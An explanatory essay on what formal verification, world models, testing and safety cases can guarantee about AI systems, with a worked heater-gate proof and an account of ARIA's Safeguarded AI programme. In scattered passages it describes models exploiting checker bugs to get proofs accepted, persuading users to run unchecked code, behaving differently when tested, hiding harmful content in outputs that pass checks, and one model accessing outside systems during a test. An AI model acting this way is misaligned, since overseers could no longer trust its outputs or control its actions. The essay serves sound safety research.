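A valid proof can establish the wrong statement. When OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs, thezvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the proofs did not mean all ten claimed results had been proved. Somebody has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, it was easy to check that the AI had proved the right statement. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a separate program compared Anthropic's statement with the one in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Mathematicians had written the Mathlib version long before. A new app has no such reference, and the model that writes the program may also write the specification. People then have to review the specification as carefully as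 they would once have reviewed the code.

The kernel can also have bugs. Mereja mentions a bug found in Lean in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Such bugs matter more when AI systems write the proofs, because a person who finds one by accident will probably report it, whereas a model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit it.

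A second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk, because a false proof would pass both only if each had a bug that let it through. For example, Rocq and Lean have both checked the fifth Busy Beaver value. Running the check on different computers similarly reduces the risk from hardware faults.

The check also covers only the outputs that are submitted to it. A model might deliver a correct program with a valid proof and add a message that persuades the user to run something else without checking it.

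### How much useful work can have a certificate?

Suppose a hospital asks a model for next month's nursing roster. A short program can confirm that every shift has enough nurses, nobody works two shifts at once, and everyone gets the legally required rest. It can't confirm that the roster is fair, or that two nurses who dislike each other will manage a night shift together. Many requests have both a part that a program can check and a part that depends on judgement.

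Some requests have hardly any part that can be checked. If somebody asks whether to accept a job, or how a company should respond to a new competitor, no certificate shows that the advice is good. A forecast has a definite right answer, but it comes too late to serve as a check. Questions of taste are harder still, since two readers can disagree about a poem without either being wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of useful work comes with an exact statement of the problem. The success rates for AI systems don't show this, because researchers chose tasks that have such a statement. Every vericoding task has a formal specification, and OpenAI's 4,000 problems were all mathematical. Everyday programming requests usually lack an exact statement. Metz observes that someone first has to define how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will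 go wrong once people use it.

The share can grow, though, because people can write more specifications, particularly for software that many others depend on, such as compilers, encryption and file formats. A proof about such a library benefits every program that uses it, so a small share of all code could account for a much larger share of the harm that bugs cause. Users can also ask for a verified tool instead of a single answer, such as a program that produces legal rosters every month. A stronger model will find more proofs, but it can't supply an exact definition of good advice if the people asking for it don't agree on one.

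## What can be guaranteed about an AI system acting in the world?

A program can check that a roster gives every nurse enough rest, because the roster and the rule are both data. But when an AI system switches on a heater or steers a drone, people care about the outcome, which depends on the heater or the wind as well as the command. A proof about the outcome therefore needs a world model, an exact statement of how the world will respond. The proof guarantees what happens in the model, and that guarantee holds in the world only as far as the model is accurate.

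Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software would not fail because of bugs in the code. This did not guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer had no defective transistors. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave the other 80% of the risk.

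### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

1. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk to accept.
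3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

This verifier has to check the consequences of an AI system's outputs, whereas network verifiers usually check how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. It can examine each output before that output takes effect, so verification doesn't require understanding how the AI system works.

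Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | A proven simplification of the laws of physics (4), or a property that holds in every possible world (5) |
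| Specification (0–7) | None, or people's intuitive judgements | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proven limit on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They consider a verifier strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee only at the top three levels. But a level 10 proof about an unreliable simulator guarantees only what happens in the simulator.

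The highest level of world model needs no description of the world. For example, the earlier proof that a system performs only the actions on a list holds whatever happens outside the computer, as long as the computer works.

### Keeping a tank below 50 °C

Suppose an AI system decides when to heat a tank of water, and the water must never reach 50 °C. Nobody has proved anything about the AI system, but a short program called the gate controls the heater's switch. Once a minute, the gate reads a thermometer. If the reading is 45 °C or less, the AI system may use the heater as it likes for the next minute. Otherwise, the gate keeps the heater off.

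The proof that the water stays below 50 °C needs seven assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The water starts at 48 °C or below | Somebody fills the tank with hotter water |
| The reading is within 1 °C of the hottest point in the tank | The thermometer sticks |
| The water warms by at most 2 °C in a minute, however the AI system uses the heater | The tank is half empty, so the water warms faster |
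| The water does not warm while the heater is off | The heater stays hot for a while |
| The heater is off whenever the gate turns it off | The switch jams |
| The gate runs every minute, exactly as its code requires | The computer crashes |
| Only the gate can turn the heater on | The AI system gets access to the switch |

The invariant is that the water is never above 48 °C. It is true at the start. If a reading is 45 °C or less, the water is at most 46 °C and can warm by at most 2 °C before the next reading, so it stays at or below 48 °C. If the reading is higher, the heater stays off and the water doesn't warm. So the water never reaches 50 °C, whatever the AI system does.

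The model only limits how fast the water can warm and does not predict its temperature, so it allows for everything the water might really do and for some things it never will. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. The online post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, explains that such a model needs to be accurate but not exact. Because the model is inexact, the gate may stop the heating earlier than necessary. If the engineers knew only that the water warms by at most 20 °C a minute, the gate would have to stop the heating at 27 °C.

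If an assumption is false, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the tank. For example, if the heater stays hot after it switches off and warms the water by another 3 °C, the water could reach 51 °C.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a simple backup system if they disagree. In the tank, the reading should never rise by more than 4 °C in a minute, because the water can warm by up to 2 °C and errors in the two readings can add up to 2 °C more. If it rises faster, something is wrong and the monitor can cut the power. But the monitor would not detect a thermometer that always reads 40 °C, because the model allows the water to stay at the same temperature. The gate would then permit heating until the water boiled.

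The post also describes designs in which the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead. It only has to show that the backup could still take over safely, not predict everything the AI system will do. For the tank, the backup is to switch the heater off. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can fly it, and that backup needs its own proof and assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for uncertainty about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If that chance is one in a million each minute, the guaranteed probability that the tank meets its specification for a year is only about 59%. The actual probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to overheating.

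### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to AGI that people can control. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and a cheap, reliable device can check its proofs. They therefore want dangerous equipment to require a proof before it operates.

Their plan extends proof-carrying code to hardware. Some chips would run only programs that come with a valid proof, and "provable contracts" would use secure hardware to check physical actions against formal rules. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, without proofs of safety, the AI would not design the virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it and the drones would not fly.

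They propose that AI discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. They don't expect to verify the neural networks behind today's language models. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave a small example of the approach. An automated method extracted an algorithm for adding numbers from a trained network and wrote it in Python, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly. Addition is an easy case, however, because it has an exact specification.

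"Provably impossible" also means impossible in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a chip's logic does not cover an attack that changes the electrical charge in its memory.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find a weakness. Gödel's theorem does not support this, because a program can run forever even if a given set of axioms cannot prove that it does. Refusing to run anything without a proof may still be a sensible rule, particularly for a nuclear weapon or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

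### Objections that a better design cannot remove

The gate only compares one number with 45, and its designers chose it because it is easy to prove correct. Unlike the control program that Alfonseca and colleagues considered, it doesn't have to judge other programs, so undecidability is not the main obstacle here.

Changing the program cannot make an inaccurate thermometer accurate. Even if every proof about a program is perfect, the model of the world those proofs rely on may therefore be wrong. Engineers can sometimes change the surroundings to fit the model, for instance by putting a fence around a robot.

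Dickson argues that most of the serious threats from AI are too complex to model. One of his examples is proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful. He believes that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Such a simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from. Dickson notes that a team at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data.

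Zac Hatfield-Dodds is just as doubtful in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee does not need an exact prediction. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by proving that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, just as the gate sometimes blocks harmless heating. According to the post, the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

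The reply deals with the need for a complete simulation, but its shortcut assumes that a virus has no other way into a cell. A proof about surface proteins wouldn't cover somebody inserting a harmful sequence directly with the gene-editing method CRISPR, a possibility Dickson had already pointed out.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would require a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare other sequences against it, but not a model of the human body. It seems far more achievable, though a new pathogen might not be on the list.

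The tank is a counterexample, though a very simple one, to the view of a commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who called it "risible" to claim that nontrivial sound models are feasible. Nobody has shown that a useful sound model of the human body is possible. Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, contrary to what the commenter thought, because it checks whether the assumptions behind the proof hold.

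*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more general worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity don't matter for today's AI systems. A guarantee is far more likely to fail because of a faulty thermometer.

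### People and the meaning of harm

People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a model should allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do. A self-driving car could assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to a certain speed. The proof would then cover careless pedestrians, but the car might hardly move in a busy street.

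That works for collisions because "collision" has an exact definition, which "harm" usually lacks. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, since a real photograph can mislead people if somebody shows it out of context. Verifying that a chatbot's answer is harmless would also require knowing who will read it and what they will do with it. Developers can substitute something measurable for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system that optimises hard for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

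The two sides largely agree on this point. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends applying the approach to electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

The post also considers a system that hides something harmful in an output that passes every check. It proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that output or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This would work for sorting a list of numbers, which has one correct result, but not for choosing a hospital roster when many are acceptable.

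### What the replies settle

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because the system needs one too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can do harm with a model good enough for one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to read the system's own model.

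Their better answer is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and they state theirs openly. An engineer who reads the tank's seven assumptions knows what to inspect. But a listed assumption can still be false, and the list may omit one that nobody thought of.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine, or an online chatbot, is the one the proof describes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These could help confirm the system's identity, but the guarantee would then also depend on that hardware.

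He expected AI to help with proofs but not, in the near term, with modelling. AI systems have since written millions of lines of proof for software, but there has been no comparable progress in modelling viruses or people. Omohundro, in a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions because he expects both much more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

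Dickson is right that a model of a physical system yields only estimates about the world, but such estimates can be very valuable. Engineers made bridges much safer without a complete model of steel, wind and traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

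### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to put these ideas into practice. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to use powerful AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that such AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding for the programme's work on applications.

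ARIA had intended to pay for specialised AI models, but general ones improved so quickly that they seemed likely to gain the same abilities anyway. According to an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme would probably have selected none of the teams that applied for this work, so it cancelled the competition. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that £18 million went to verification tools instead, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

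Another reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that the original plan assumed dangerous AI models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect against a model that people run without it.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on Android phones and systems that contain AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

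The programme's results so far are useful but preparatory. One team, SAILS, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems, but has not yet produced one that runs a supply chain under a guarantee. ARIA attributes the change of plan to rapid progress in AI, not to the difficulty of modelling. Even so, the programme has moved towards software, where Dickson thought proofs would work best.

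### How much can testing establish?

Testing needs no world model, because testers observe the results directly. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is larger. So after n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

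After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Reaching the same confidence for one in a million takes about three million trials, and more if any of them fails. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that case is about 63%, and raising it to 95% would take three million safe miles.

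The limit holds only for conditions like those in the tests. For example, other drivers may drive more aggressively once they get used to self-driving cars. An AI system might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Random testing can miss faults that someone who wants the system to fail could exploit. The earlier program that misbehaves when a scrambled 128-bit number equals one particular value would almost certainly pass three million random tests. The testers' upper bound on its failure rate would be correct, because random inputs hardly ever trigger the fault, but anyone who knew the right input could trigger it every time.

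Developers can reduce failure rates by combining safeguards. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous request in a million gets past both. But filters trained on similar data may well miss the same requests, in which case the second adds much less.

Testing and proof also work well together. In the tank, engineers can test the switch, the heater and the thermometer, which are much simpler than the AI system. The proof then covers everything the AI system might do, as long as those parts behave as they did in the tests.

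### What developers offer instead of proofs

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for the tank would include the proof about the gate, measurements of how fast the water warms and a schedule for inspecting the switch. For a large language model, almost all the evidence would have to come from tests and safeguards.

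AI companies mostly promise to follow procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its released models. In some cases it also covers models used internally, because these might get around human oversight. Such procedures can lead a company to pause training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. A pause like this is a decision about risk and does not prove that the next run will be safe.

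An argument for safety, like a proof, can fail because it rests on a false assumption about the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives examples from tests in which models could reach the internet from environments that were not properly isolated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. The company concluded that it needed several layers, including explicit limits in the model's instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a test. Such layers help most when no single mistake can disable them all.
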